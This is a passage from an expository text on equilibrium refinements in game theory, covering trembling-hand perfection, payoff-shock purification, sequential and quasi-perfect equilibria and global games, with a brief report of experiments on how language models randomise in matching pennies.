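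Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative that lets the players' choices be correlated and gives each action its own allowance for error. It lowers the divergence to 0.004 for people, but only to 0.235 for the models. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because the alternative has four adjustable parameters in a two-by-two game, while the logit QRE has one, and they assessed both on the data used to fit them.

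An estimated λ also means something different for a language model, which generates text by sampling from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that temperature and λ enter the choice probabilities in the same way. A fitted λ therefore reflects both the model's sensitivity to payoffs and the temperature chosen by whoever runs it.

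Foster's experiment shows that human-like averages can hide very different behaviour. Six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, played asymmetric matching pennies with the large prize set at 2, 4 or 8 times the base prize. When they reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95–99.7% of replies at the highest prize, close to the 96% of human subjects who did. But the models hardly randomised. Gemma 4, for example, chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 prompt versions with the two higher prizes. At the lowest prize, where the payoffs favour neither action, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. It averaged 50% there, exactly the Nash prediction, only because Foster varied the order.

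In many of the replies Foster read, the model had computed the correct equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. When Foster offered the models a random-number generator, Haiku and Luna used it in most games and came close to equilibrium. The other four either used it less often as the prize rose or continued to choose badly as the column player. An opponent who had learned how they played could earn about 4–14% more against them than in equilibrium.

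## Which equilibria does each model remove when players move simultaneously?

When players move simultaneously, the two models break ties differently. Selten's trembles remove every equilibrium that contains a weakly dominated strategy. Harsanyi's shocks remove different equilibria depending on their distribution, and if a theorist may choose any distribution, the shocks remove none.

### Perfection and weak dominance

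Each strategy in a perfect equilibrium is a best response to some completely mixed strategies of the opponents. A weakly dominated strategy does worse against these than the strategy that dominates it, so it cannot be part of a perfect equilibrium.

Van Damme notes that the converse also holds with two players: if neither strategy in a Nash equilibrium is weakly dominated, the equilibrium is perfect. Call the equilibrium strategies s₁ and s₂. By the separating hyperplane theorem, an undominated s₁ is a best response to some completely mixed strategy t₂ of player 2. It is also a best response to s₂, because the pair is an equilibrium. Player 1's expected payoff is linear in player 2's probabilities, so s₁ is a best response to any mixture of the two, such as 99% s₂ and 1% t₂. As the share of t₂ shrinks to zero, these mixtures remain completely mixed and converge to s₂. The same argument works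 for player 2, so the equilibrium is perfect.

This argument fails with three players. Suppose players 2 and 3 each have a good action that always gives them 1 and a bad action that always gives them 0. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and gets the following payoffs.

| Who chooses the bad action? | Neither | Only player 2 | Only player 3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

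In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses Bottom and players 2 and 3 choose their good actions. Bottom isn't weakly dominated, because it is better than Top when players 2 and 3 both choose their bad actions. But if each of them trembles independently with probability 0.01, exactly one trembles with probability 0.0198 and both tremble with probability 0.0001, so Top's expected payoff is higher by 0.0197. Smaller trembles make a double mistake even rarer relative to a single one, so Top remains better and the equilibrium isn't perfect.

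Bottom would be the better choice if the mistakes tended to coincide. For example, it would be better by 0.008 if both players erred together with probability 0.01 and each erred alone with probability 0.001. According to van Damme, a strategy is undominated exactly when it is a best response to some completely mixed strategy of the opponents, which may be *correlated*. Correlation requires at least two opponents, so only then can Selten's assumption of independent mistakes exclude equilibria that weak dominance alone would allow.

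In games with infinitely many actions, the only equilibrium may consist of dominated strategies, so the result that perfect equilibria are undominated has to be weakened. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) offers a definition that coincides with Selten's when the action sets are finite. Under mild conditions, the equilibria it selects satisfy limit undominatedness, a weaker property that also allows limits of undominated strategies.

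### Why the models agree on almost all games

Regular equilibria survive both kinds of noise. The purification theorem establishes this for Harsanyi's shocks. With Selten's trembles, each player lapses with a small probability. The expected payoffs for every combination of *intended* actions then form an ordinary payoff table that differs slightly from the original, and its equilibria are those of the perturbed game. A regular equilibrium moves only slightly when payoffs change slightly, so the perturbed game has an equilibrium nearby for every pattern of sufficiently small trembles. Regular equilibria are therefore strictly perfect, not just perfect.

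In the mixed equilibrium of the tough/weak game, each player is tough with probability 0.6. If players lapse 2% of the time and then choose either action with equal probability, they intend to be tough with probability 0.602 and are actually tough with probability 0.6. With payoff shocks of scale 0.01, they are tough with probability 0.598. In both models, play approaches the mixed equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

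In almost all normal-form games, every equilibrium is regular, so neither model removes any and the two agree. They can disagree only when some payoffs are tied, as the rules of a game often make them.

For example, three people vote by majority between two proposals, and each values the better one at 1 and the worse one at 0. If all three vote for the worse proposal, no one can change the result alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But voting for the worse proposal is weakly dominated, because a voter decides the outcome whenever the other two split. If each voter trembles with probability 0.01, the other two split about 2% of the time, so voting for the better proposal is the only best response and the bad equilibrium isn't perfect.

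### The two-by-two game with payoff shocks

In the two-by-two game used throughout, D and R are weakly dominated. The row player's expected payoff is higher from U than from D by q, the probability that the column player chooses L. Similarly, the column player's expected payoff is higher from L than from R by the probability that the row player chooses U.

Now add a private bonus of 0.1·y to the row player's payoff from D, and an independent bonus of the same kind to the column player's payoff from R. The bonus may be negative. The row player chooses U when

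q > 0.1·y.

Suppose first that y is uniform on [−1, 1]. Half of all row players dislike D, so they choose U whatever they expect column players to do, and at least half of all column players choose L for the same reason. U is then better than D by at least 0.5 before the bonus, so a bonus of at most 0.1 cannot make D the better choice. Every row player therefore chooses U and every column player chooses L, so (U, L) is the only equilibrium. The same reasoning applies at any scale below 0.5, so (D, R) is not a limit of equilibria of these disturbed games.

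Suppose instead that y is uniform on [1, 2] with probability 0.99 and uniform on [−1, 1] with probability 0.01. Nearly everyone now has a slight liking for the dominated action. Let p be the probability of U, which in equilibrium equals the probability of L. As long as p is at most 0.1, only players from the rare group ever choose U or L, and

p = 0.01 · (10p + 1)/2, which gives p ≈ 0.0053.

So there is an equilibrium in which both players choose their dominated action about 99.5% of the time. By choosing D, a typical row player gains at least 0.1 from the bonus and loses only about 0.005 on average, because the column player rarely chooses L. (U, L) also remains an equilibrium, since switching to D would give up a payoff of 1 for a bonus of at most 0.2.

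A similar liking can preserve the bad equilibrium in the voting example. Suppose that voters get a small private pleasure from supporting the worse proposal, with the same distribution as the bonus above. In one equilibrium, each votes for the better proposal only about 0.6% of the time. The other two voters then split about 1% of the time, so a single vote rarely changes the result. A vote for the better proposal is therefore worth only about 0.01, and the typical voter's pleasure, worth at least 0.1, easily outweighs it.

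### One distribution or any sequence?

The equilibrium near (D, R) does not survive if we keep the second distribution and only shrink its scale. Let e be the scale, 0.1 so far, and let δ be the probability of the group whose y lies between −1 and 1. An equilibrium near (D, R) exists only if δ is at most e, and in it

p = δe/(2e − δ).

The table compares two ways to make the shocks vanish. In the middle column, δ stays at 0.01. In the last column, δ equals e², so players who might dislike the dominated action become rarer as the shocks shrink.

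| Scale of shocks, e | Probability of U (and of L), δ = 0.01 | Probability of U (and of L), δ = e² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 0.0067 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.00005 |
| 0.005 | no equilibrium near (D, R) | 0.00001 |

If δ is fixed, the share of players who dislike the dominated action stays constant as e falls, while the bonus that makes the other players ignore them shrinks. Once e is below 0.01, the bonus is too small to have this effect, and only (U, L) remains. If δ = e², the equilibria converge to (D, R).

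Two claims about purification appear to conflict because they rely on different definitions. The first is that equilibria in which players use dominated strategies, such as (D, R), cannot be purified. This is true of (D, R) if the definition takes one distribution with shocks of both signs and scales it down, as Harsanyi's theorem does. The second is that every Nash equilibrium can be purified, which is true if the definition allows any sequence of distributions that converges to no shock.

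A theorist who may choose the shocks freely can justify any Nash equilibrium of any finite game. To prove this for a given equilibrium and any e > 0, suppose each player gets a bonus between e and 2e for one action, drawn at random with that player's own equilibrium probabilities. Every action with positive probability is already a best response to the equilibrium, so each player strictly prefers the action with the bonus. Nobody randomises, but each player's opponents still face the equilibrium probabilities.

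In their work on game trees, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe call a strategy profile purifiable if it is a limit for *some* sequence of shock distributions, and strongly purifiable if it is a limit for *every* sequence. In the two-by-two game, (U, L) is strongly purifiable and (D, R) is only purifiable. Selten's concept has a similar pair, perfect and strictly perfect equilibrium, but even perfection, the weaker standard, rules out (D, R) because no sequence of trembles supports it. With payoff shocks, each Nash equilibrium has at least one sequence that supports it.

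The choice of standard also matters in applied models. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (2020) studies games in which a sender decides what evidence to show a receiver. The evidence shown does not affect the payoffs, so these games have built-in ties and are not among the "almost all" games that Harsanyi's result covers. Some of their purifiable equilibria are limits of equilibria for only some sequences of disturbed games, although in almost all evidence games they are limits for any sequence.

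### When do payoff shocks lead to perfect equilibria?

Payoff shocks do not always remove weakly dominated strategies, even when they follow one ordinary distribution that is scaled down. In the earlier game, B is as good as T against L but worse by 2 against R, and R always gives the column player 2 less than L. If the shocks are small and bounded, the column player never chooses R, so the row player's choice between T and B depends only on the row player's own shocks. If those shocks favour neither action, the row player chooses B half the time at every scale. The only perfect equilibrium, (T, L), is therefore not a limit of equilibria of these disturbed games.

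In Myerson's three-by-three game, small payoff shocks can remove the equilibrium (M, C), which trembles keep. (M, C) is perfect only because players may tremble to B and R. In an equilibrium near (M, C), those actions lose about 7, so nobody with a small payoff shock would choose them. Without B and R, T is better than M by the probability of L, and L is better than C by the probability of T. If the shocks favour neither of two tied actions, players choose T and L at least half the time. T and L are then better by at least a half, which is more than small shocks can offset, so (M, C) disappears. For a given distribution of shocks, Harsanyi's model may therefore keep an equilibrium that Selten's removes, or remove one that Selten's keeps.

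The two models give the same equilibria if players occasionally have very unusual payoffs. Suppose that with a small probability a player's payoffs make one action best whatever the others do, that every action has some chance of being this one, and that otherwise the payoffs are exactly those in the original table. The unusual payoffs then have the same effect as Selten's minimum probabilities, so the equilibria are those of a perturbed game and their limits are perfect.

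Players with ordinary payoffs still avoid weakly dominated strategies if the shocks to their payoffs are small enough. In the game with T and B, suppose δ is now the probability that a player has unusual payoffs, with each action equally likely to be the favoured one. Then the column player chooses R with probability at least δ/2, and T is better than B by at least δ. If ordinary shocks can change the difference between T and B by at most e, and e is below δ, every row player with ordinary payoffs chooses T. More generally, in a two-player game a weakly dominated strategy loses at least some fixed multiple of δ, because every opposing action has a probability of at least that order. If e shrinks faster than δ, all limits are undominated and hence perfect. For the same reason, (D, R) survived only when players who might dislike the dominated action were rare relative to the size of everyone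 else's bonus.

Proper equilibrium requires more, because mistakes that lose more must become much rarer than mistakes that lose less. The extreme-value shocks behind the logit rule partly meet this requirement. At precision λ, an action that loses 2 is exp(−λ) times as likely as one that loses 1, and this ratio falls to zero as λ grows. But the requirement can fail when the difference between two losses also shrinks to zero, as happens with T and B under logit shocks.

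### What does rationality alone rule out?

All these results assume equilibrium, so players correctly predict how the others behave. In *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) drop that assumption and ask which strategies rational players might choose if they have small doubts about one another's payoffs and need not agree about what the others will do.

Without such doubts, it may seem reasonable to delete every weakly dominated strategy, then delete any that have become weakly dominated in the smaller game, and continue until no weakly dominated strategies remain. The following game shows why doubts interrupt this process.

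| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Y** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

L weakly dominates R for the column player. Once R is gone, X weakly dominates Y, and once Y is gone, L is better than C. Repeated deletion leaves only (X, L).

But suppose the row player thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the column player has different payoffs and will choose R, and otherwise expects L. Then Y has an expected payoff of 1 and X has 0.999, so Y is rational. A column player who considers Y more likely than X can then rationally choose C. Only R is ruled out for a column player with the payoffs in the table.

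Dekel and Fudenberg prove that this holds generally. If players almost certainly have the payoffs in the table, rationality justifies one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. Players need to know only their own payoffs for the first round, but in later rounds they must rule out some of their opponents' actions. Small doubts about payoffs can then reverse a weak advantage, as they did for X and Y, but not a strict one. In the proof, players are either "sane", with the original payoffs, or "crazy", indifferent among all their strategies and so liable to play any of them.

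The result changes if the doubts take another form. If almost all players have payoffs that are only close to the original ones, strategies that would survive after some small change in payoffs are also justified. In the two-by-two game, D and R are therefore justified again, since a bonus of 0.01 is enough to stop them from being dominated. Dekel and Fudenberg note that if opponents may know more about a player's payoffs than the player does, only the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies remains justified.

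*The equivalence of the Dekel-Fudenberg iterative procedure and weakly perfect rationalizability* (2000) shows that Dekel and Fudenberg's payoff doubts and a version of Selten's trembles remove exactly the same strategies when players are rational but need not be in equilibrium.

### Why independence matters

Strict equilibria always survive small shocks in a disturbed game because a player's own shock contains no information about anyone else's. Suppose two players each choose whether to invest. Investing pays 1 if both invest and 0 otherwise, while staying out pays 0.6. Both investing and both staying out are strict equilibria. If each player's payoff from staying out varies independently by up to 0.01, a player who expects the other to invest still prefers to invest, since investing pays 1 and staying out pays at most 0.61. Both equilibria also survive small trembles.

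The result is very different in a global game, a model that van Damme developed with Hans Carlsson. Players are unsure about a feature of the game that affects them all, and each observes it with a small private error. Suppose a player who stays out gets a payoff x, which is the same for both players and drawn uniformly between −1 and 2. Each player sees x plus an independent error drawn uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01.

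A player whose signal is above 1 stays out, because staying out has an expected payoff greater than 1 and investing yields at most 1. If a player's signal is 0.999, the other player's signal is above 1 with probability 0.45, and the other then stays out. Investing therefore has an expected payoff of at most 0.55, so the player with signal 0.999 stays out too. The same argument applies to lower and lower signals. If players stay out whenever their signal is above c, a player with a signal just below c thinks the other player's signal is about equally likely to be above or below c. Investing then has an expected payoff of at most about 1/2, so staying out is better as long as c is above 1/2.

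The same reasoning works upwards from signals below 0, where players always invest. The two chains of reasoning meet at 1/2, so players invest if their signal is below 1/2 and stay out if it is above. When x is 0.6, both players stay out and receive 0.6 each. Both investing would give them 1 each and is a strict equilibrium when x is known, but making the errors smaller does not restore it.

At x = 0.6, both players know that investing together would be better. But a player with a signal of 0.6 cannot rule out that the other's signal is almost 0.62, and a player with that signal cannot rule out that the other's is almost 0.64. After about twenty such steps, the signals are above 1, where nobody invests. The disturbed game has no such chain, because the players' shocks are independent and nobody's payoff from staying out can exceed 0.61.

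In two-by-two games, Carlsson and van Damme's model selects a single equilibrium. In symmetric games like this one, it is the equilibrium whose action is better against an opponent equally likely to choose either. The model must allow chance to draw a game in which one action is best whatever the other player does. If x could only lie between 0.55 and 0.65, for example, neither chain could start.

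Doubts about payoffs can also justify more equilibria when players' private information is correlated. Van Damme reports results by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine that show this for players who are almost certain that the original payoffs apply. If some players may know more about an opponent's payoffs than the opponent does, such doubts can justify every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Okada's *A note on the perfectness concept and the information structures of games* (1981) also distinguishes stability against small changes in what players know from Selten's stability against mistakes, and gives an example in which equilibria do not survive such changes.

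## Which equilibria does each model remove when players move in sequence?

When players move simultaneously, a theorist who can choose the payoff shocks freely can justify any Nash equilibrium. When they move in sequence and the shocks apply to the payoffs at the end points of the game tree, some Nash equilibria cannot be justified this way. Play then reaches every decision point with positive probability, so plans for unlikely events affect expected payoffs.

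In the bad equilibrium of the entry game, the entrant stays out because the established firm plans to fight. If the shocks apply to the normal form, the established firm can receive a bonus of 0.01 for planning to fight even when nobody enters, which is enough to preserve the threat. If they apply to the tree instead, both plans receive the same shock when the entrant stays out, because the game ends at the same point under either plan. The plans lead to different outcomes only after entry, where the firm's payoff before shocks is 1 higher from giving way than from fighting.

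The threat therefore fails as long as some entrants enter. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe and Dilmé ensure that some do by allowing large shocks that become rarer as the disturbed games approach the original. A few entrants then prefer to enter whatever they expect the established firm to do, and an established firm fights them only if its own shocks outweigh the loss of 1. The probability that they do goes to zero, so the equilibrium with the threat is not purifiable.

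### Sequential equilibrium

Selten's trembles also remove the threat, but to check that an equilibrium is perfect, a theorist has to compare strategies against the trembles themselves. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium, which uses trembles only to determine what players believe. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at each information set, meaning a probability for each point where the player might be. Every strategy must be optimal at every information set, reached or not, given the beliefs there and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent, which means that some sequence of completely mixed profiles converges to the equilibrium and satisfies

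μ(h) = lim Pₖ(h) / Pₖ(I).

Here μ(h) is the belief that play is at point h, I is the information set that contains h, and Pₖ is the probability that play gets there under the k-th profile. In Selten's horse, for example, player 3's belief about which of the other two players went down depends on the relative size of their trembles.

Every finite game tree has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, according to the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015). Every extensive-form perfect equilibrium is also sequential, because a strategy that is optimal against vanishing trembles is still optimal in the limit. But some sequential equilibria are not perfect. One is (D, R) in the two-by-two game where (U, L) pays each player 1 and (D, R) pays each player 2, if the row player moves first, unseen by the column player. It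 is sequential because R is as good as L for a column player who believes that the row player chose D.

A small change in payoffs can make D the better choice for the row player. Suppose both players receive 2.02 instead of 2 at (D, R), and each trembles with probability 0.01. The row player then expects 0.99 × 2.02 = 1.9998 from D and 1.99 from U. Kreps and Wilson proved the general result that a profile is a sequential equilibrium exactly when it is a limit of equilibria of games with small trembles and slightly different payoffs.

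Sequential and perfect equilibrium differ only when payoffs are tied in special ways. According to *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium an extension*, Kreps and Wilson showed that for almost all payoffs at the end points, almost all sequential equilibria are perfect. In 1994 Lawrence Blume and William Zame showed that for almost all such payoffs, all sequential equilibria are perfect.

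### Should players allow for their own mistakes?

In van Damme's earlier example, player 1 lets player 2 decide for fear of making a mistake. This choice is extensive-form perfect but weakly dominated. In 1995, Jean-François Mertens complained that theorists often preferred Selten's concept to sequential equilibrium because they wrongly believed it avoids dominated strategies. According to Blume and Meier, Harsanyi and Selten had repeated this error in their 1988 book, citing a paper by Mertens himself and Elon Kohlberg.

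Mertens preferred van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium and called it "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". A profile is quasi-perfect if some sequence of completely mixed profiles converges to it and, at every information set, each player's strategy from there on is optimal against the *other* players' strategies in the sequence. Players assume that they will carry out their own plans without error. If player 2 makes a mistake with probability 0.01, player 1 expects a payoff of 1 from keeping the decision and 0.99 from handing it over, so player 1 keeps it.

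Quasi-perfect equilibria are sequential and normal-form perfect, so they contain no weakly dominated strategies. Van Damme also proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a normal form leads to a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. Since every finite game has a proper equilibrium, every finite tree with perfect recall has a quasi-perfect equilibrium.

Blume and Meier object that it can be just as odd to ignore one's own mistakes. Suppose a single player can take 1 immediately or move on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Moving on is quasi-perfect, although it can only create an opportunity to slip. They propose that players should allow for their own future slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than other people's. If the player's own slips have probability 0.0001 and player 2's have probability 0.01, moving on gives an expected payoff of 0.9999, so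 taking 1 immediately is better. In van Damme's example, keeping the decision gives 0.9999 and handing it over gives 0.99, so keeping it is better. Blume and Meier prove that every finite tree with perfect recall has such an equilibrium and that all such equilibria are quasi-perfect. They need not be perfect in Selten's sense, because in some games no equilibrium is both perfect and quasi-perfect.

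These disputes, too, depend on ties. In van Damme's example, player 1 receives the same payoff of 1 from the good option whoever chooses it. If the good option were worth slightly more to player 1 when the other player chose it, player 1 should hand over the decision under all three concepts. If it were worth slightly less, player 1 should keep the decision under all three. Pimienta and Shen (2010), in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, prove that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs. They first show that every sequential equilibrium is a limit of approximately quasi-perfect equilibria of games with slightly different payoffs. Polynomial equations and inequalities define all these sets of equilibria, so the sets can change abruptly only at exceptional payoffs, which form a set of lower dimension, like a line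 in a plane. For all other payoffs, the proof works without the small changes in payoffs.

Theorists who want rules that cover every game still have reason to choose between the concepts. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) require every solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium and to stay the same when strategically irrelevant strategies or players are added. For almost all payoffs, any rule that meets these requirements selects outcomes that are stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, meaning that they survive every sequence of small trembles over whole plans.

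### Which equilibria of a tree are purifiable?

Dilmé answers this question with a result connecting Harsanyi's shocks to Selten's trembles. The result is easiest to understand through a three-move game that Dilmé takes from Philip Reny.

| Course of play | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stops | 2 | 2 |
| 1 continues, 2 stops | 1 | 1 |
| Both continue, 1 chooses low | 0 | 0 |
| Both continue, 1 chooses high | 3 | 3 |

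At the last move, player 1 does better by choosing high. Player 2 should therefore continue, and so should player 1 at the start. In the only subgame-perfect outcome, both receive 3. But there are also Nash equilibria in which player 1 stops immediately because player 2 would stop if given the move.

Suppose that player 1 intends to stop and that the trembles apply to whole plans. The plan "continue, then low" has a tremble of 1/10, and every other plan of either player has a tremble of 1/100. If player 2 sees player 1 continue, the probability that player 1 will choose high is

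(1/100) / (1/10 + 1/100) = 1/11.

Player 2 expects 3/11 from continuing and 1 from stopping, and so stops as often as the trembles allow. Player 1 then expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 from the plan "continue, then high", which is less than the 2 from stopping. If 1/n and 1/n² replace 1/10 and 1/100, Player 2 expects 3/(n + 1) from continuing, which is below 1 for every n above 2. The equilibrium therefore persists as the trembles shrink to zero, so the outcome (2, 2) is normal-form perfect.

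Separate trembles at each decision point lead to the opposite result. If player 1 continued by mistake but would choose high at the last move with probability 0.99, player 2 would expect a payoff of 2.97 from continuing. Dilmé interprets trembles over whole plans as behavioural types, so a surprising move is evidence that the player is irrational rather than that a rational player slipped once.

Payoff shocks can create the same suspicion without any irrational players. Suppose that with probability 0.10 player 1 has a bonus of 10 at each of two end points, the one where player 2 stops and the one where player 1 chooses low. "Continue, then low" is then player 1's best plan whatever player 2 does. With probability 0.01, the second bonus is at the end point for high instead, which makes "continue, then high" best. When player 1 continues, player 2 again expects that player 1 will probably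 choose low. The choice probabilities are nearly the same as those with trembles.

Dilmé defines a sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies as a limit of equilibria of games in which players tremble over whole plans and payoffs differ slightly from those of the original game. Kreps and Wilson characterise sequential equilibrium in the same way, but with trembles over single actions. Dilmé proves that the purifiable equilibria of a game tree are exactly the sequential equilibria in mixed strategies. For almost all payoffs, they are also exactly the normal-form perfect equilibria.

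Dilmé proves that every purifiable equilibrium has this form as follows. As the shocks vanish, almost all players have payoffs close to the original ones, so a plan that keeps a positive probability in the limit must be nearly optimal at every decision point it allows play to reach. Working backwards from the last decisions, Dilmé adjusts the payoffs slightly until the plan is exactly optimal, and treats all the other plans as trembles. To prove the converse, Dilmé uses rare large shocks to reproduce the trembles, as in the example with bonuses of 10.

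For almost all payoffs, Harsanyi's shocks at the end points of a game tree and Selten's trembles over whole plans keep the same equilibria. Separate trembles at each decision point are a stricter test, because for almost all payoffs every extensive-form perfect outcome is also normal-form perfect, but a normal-form perfect outcome need not be extensive-form perfect.

The same outcomes follow from a condition on beliefs. Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, argues that it is hard to justify expecting rational play in parts of a game that players can reach only by violating rationality. In Reny's weakly sequential equilibrium, a player's strategy must be optimal only at the information sets that the strategy itself does not rule out. In the three-move game, player 1 can plan to stop and to choose low if they move again, because stopping rules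 out the later move. Player 2's strategy does not rule out player 2's move, so it must be optimal there, and stopping is optimal if player 2 expects player 1 to choose low. Dilmé proves that weakly sequential equilibria and sequential equilibria in mixed strategies have the same outcomes. If no player moves more than once along any path, these are also the outcomes of ordinary sequential equilibria.

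The table applies the concepts to three earlier examples.

| Concept | Threat to fight an entrant | Stopping immediately in the three-move game | Handing over a decision for fear of slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Extensive-form perfect | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Quasi-perfect | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Normal-form perfect | Removed | Kept | Removed |
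| Purifiable | Removed | Kept | Kept |

### Centipedes, beer and quiche

Bhaskar and Stinchcombe study a version of the disturbed game in which the shocks are independent across end points as well as players. They begin with games of perfect information, in which players see all earlier moves, and assume that the payoffs have no special ties. Backward induction, which solves the game from its last decisions to its first, then gives a single strategy profile. If no player moves more than once along any path, this profile is the only purifiable one, and it is strongly purifiable, meaning that it is a limit for every sequence of shocks.

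The result is weaker in the centipede game, where players move repeatedly. Under backward induction, players take the larger share at every move. But if player 1 passes at the start, player 2 cannot conclude that player 1 will probably take at the next opportunity, even if the shocks are independent and tiny. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, describe the same worry in terms of beliefs, since a player who sees one departure from backward induction may expect another. The backward-induction profile of the centipede is therefore purifiable but not strongly purifiable.

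These doubts concern only what players would do after a surprise. In every purifiable profile of the centipede game, the first player still takes immediately. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, derives this outcome from the modest assumption that, at the start, the players commonly know that everyone will choose rationally at the points that play actually reaches.

Bhaskar and Stinchcombe also consider symmetric purification, in which each player's shocks have the same distribution at every end point. In the centipede game, only the backward-induction profile can be purified this way, and it can be purified with every sequence of such distributions.

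Symmetry also removes the outcome (2, 2) in the three-move game. Before the shocks, player 1 gets 3 more from high than from low. If the shocks to high and low have the same distribution and are independent of the other shocks, high is at least as likely as low even among players who continue. Player 2 therefore expects at least 1.5 from continuing and stops only if their own shocks are large. But symmetry is a strong assumption, because it excludes a player who is more likely to have a hidden liking for one ending than for another, and the (2, 2) outcome depends on that possibility.

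Symmetric purification can also select equilibria in signalling games, where an informed player moves first and an uninformed one responds. In an example by In-Koo Cho and Kreps, a stranger is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and has beer or quiche for breakfast. A bully sees the breakfast and decides whether to fight, but wants to fight only if the stranger is probably weak. Strong strangers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. The stranger gains 1 from having the preferred breakfast and 2 from avoiding a fight.

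In one equilibrium all strangers have beer, and in another they all have quiche. The quiche equilibrium requires the bully to think that anyone who orders beer is probably weak. If the bully fights every beer drinker, a strong stranger who switches from quiche to beer loses 1 and a weak one loses 3. If both types' shocks have the same distribution, strong strangers are at least as likely to have a shock large enough to make them switch, and there are nine times as many of them. The bully should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is probably strong, and should not fight. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe show that, of these two equilibria, only the beer one is symmetrically purifiable.

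The beer equilibrium still requires a suitable distribution of shocks. The bully must think that a stranger who orders quiche is probably weak, although only one stranger in ten is. So a weak stranger must be more than nine times as likely as a strong one to have a shock large enough to make them switch to quiche. This holds for distributions in which large shocks are much rarer than moderate ones.

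Under D1, a common rule for such games, the receiver attributes an unexpected signal to the type that would gain from it under the widest range of responses. Symmetric purification is in general neither stronger nor weaker than D1.

### How much doubt about payoffs is reasonable?

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, ask when a theorist who is slightly unsure of the payoffs should reject an equilibrium. Because a strict equilibrium passes all the standard refinements, they hesitate to reject an equilibrium that is a limit of strict equilibria in games where the players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. Whether to reject an equilibrium therefore depends on what the players may know about one another.

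The entry game illustrates the earlier result that every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium survives if players may know more about an opponent's payoffs than the opponent does. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fight would earn each firm 2, and only the entrant knows whether it would. The entrant enters if a fight would be profitable and stays out otherwise. The established firm therefore infers from entry that it should fight, and the prospect of a fight deters the entrant in the other 99% of cases.

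That argument fails if the established firm knows its own payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues then assume that all players know their own payoffs and that their private information is independent, as in Harsanyi's model. Under these assumptions, a pure-strategy equilibrium survives if and only if arbitrarily small changes to the payoffs at the end points can make it normal-form perfect. They call this condition "quasi-perfect", but it differs from van Damme's concept of that name. Dilmé later reached a similar result. The condition also allows some equilibria that are not subgame perfect.

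More equilibria survive if players know their own payoffs but their private information is correlated, perhaps because they learned game theory from similar teachers. In one three-player example, the third player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0 if the other two choose independently. But if the third player suspects that the other two have unusual payoffs that make their choices match, neither of the third player's two risky actions has an expected payoff above −0.5. The third player then prefers to opt out, which preserves an equilibrium that independent doubts about the other two would remove.

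### Outcomes that survive every small doubt

Fudenberg and colleagues accept an equilibrium if some small doubts about payoffs support it. Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs*, require it to survive all such doubts, including those where one player knows more about another's payoffs. The players must still be almost certain that the original payoffs apply.

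Very few plans pass this test. In one game, player 1 can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or continue, which lets player 2 choose X or Y. X gives both players 1, while Y gives 3 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 stops because player 2 would choose X. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the players are in a different version, where player 1 always prefers to continue and player 2 gets 2 from Y and 1 from X. Only player 1 knows which version they are playing.

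If an ordinary player 1 always stopped, player 2 would treat continuing as proof of the unusual version and choose Y. An ordinary player 1 would then do better by continuing, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. In equilibrium, an ordinary player 1 instead continues with probability about 0.0101, which makes the two versions equally likely once player 2 has to move. Player 2 chooses X and Y with probability 1/2 each, so an ordinary player 1 expects a payoff of 2 from continuing, the same as from stopping. Player 2's behaviour is now far from the original plan, but player 1 still stops about 98% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the unusual version becomes rarer.

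Takahashi and Tercieux therefore test outcomes (the probabilities of reaching each end point) instead of complete strategies. They prove that every finite game tree has at least one robust outcome for almost all payoffs. Every robust outcome is stable in the sense of Kohlberg and Mertens and results from a proper equilibrium. If all players see earlier moves and no player has the same payoff at two end points, the backward-induction outcome is the only robust one. In the three-move game, the only robust outcome therefore gives each player 3. The outcome that gives each player 2 is purifiable, but only because some small doubts support it.

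The test can also remove outcomes that are subgame perfect. Suppose player 1 can either take an outside option that pays each player 2 or enter a simultaneous game with these payoffs.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

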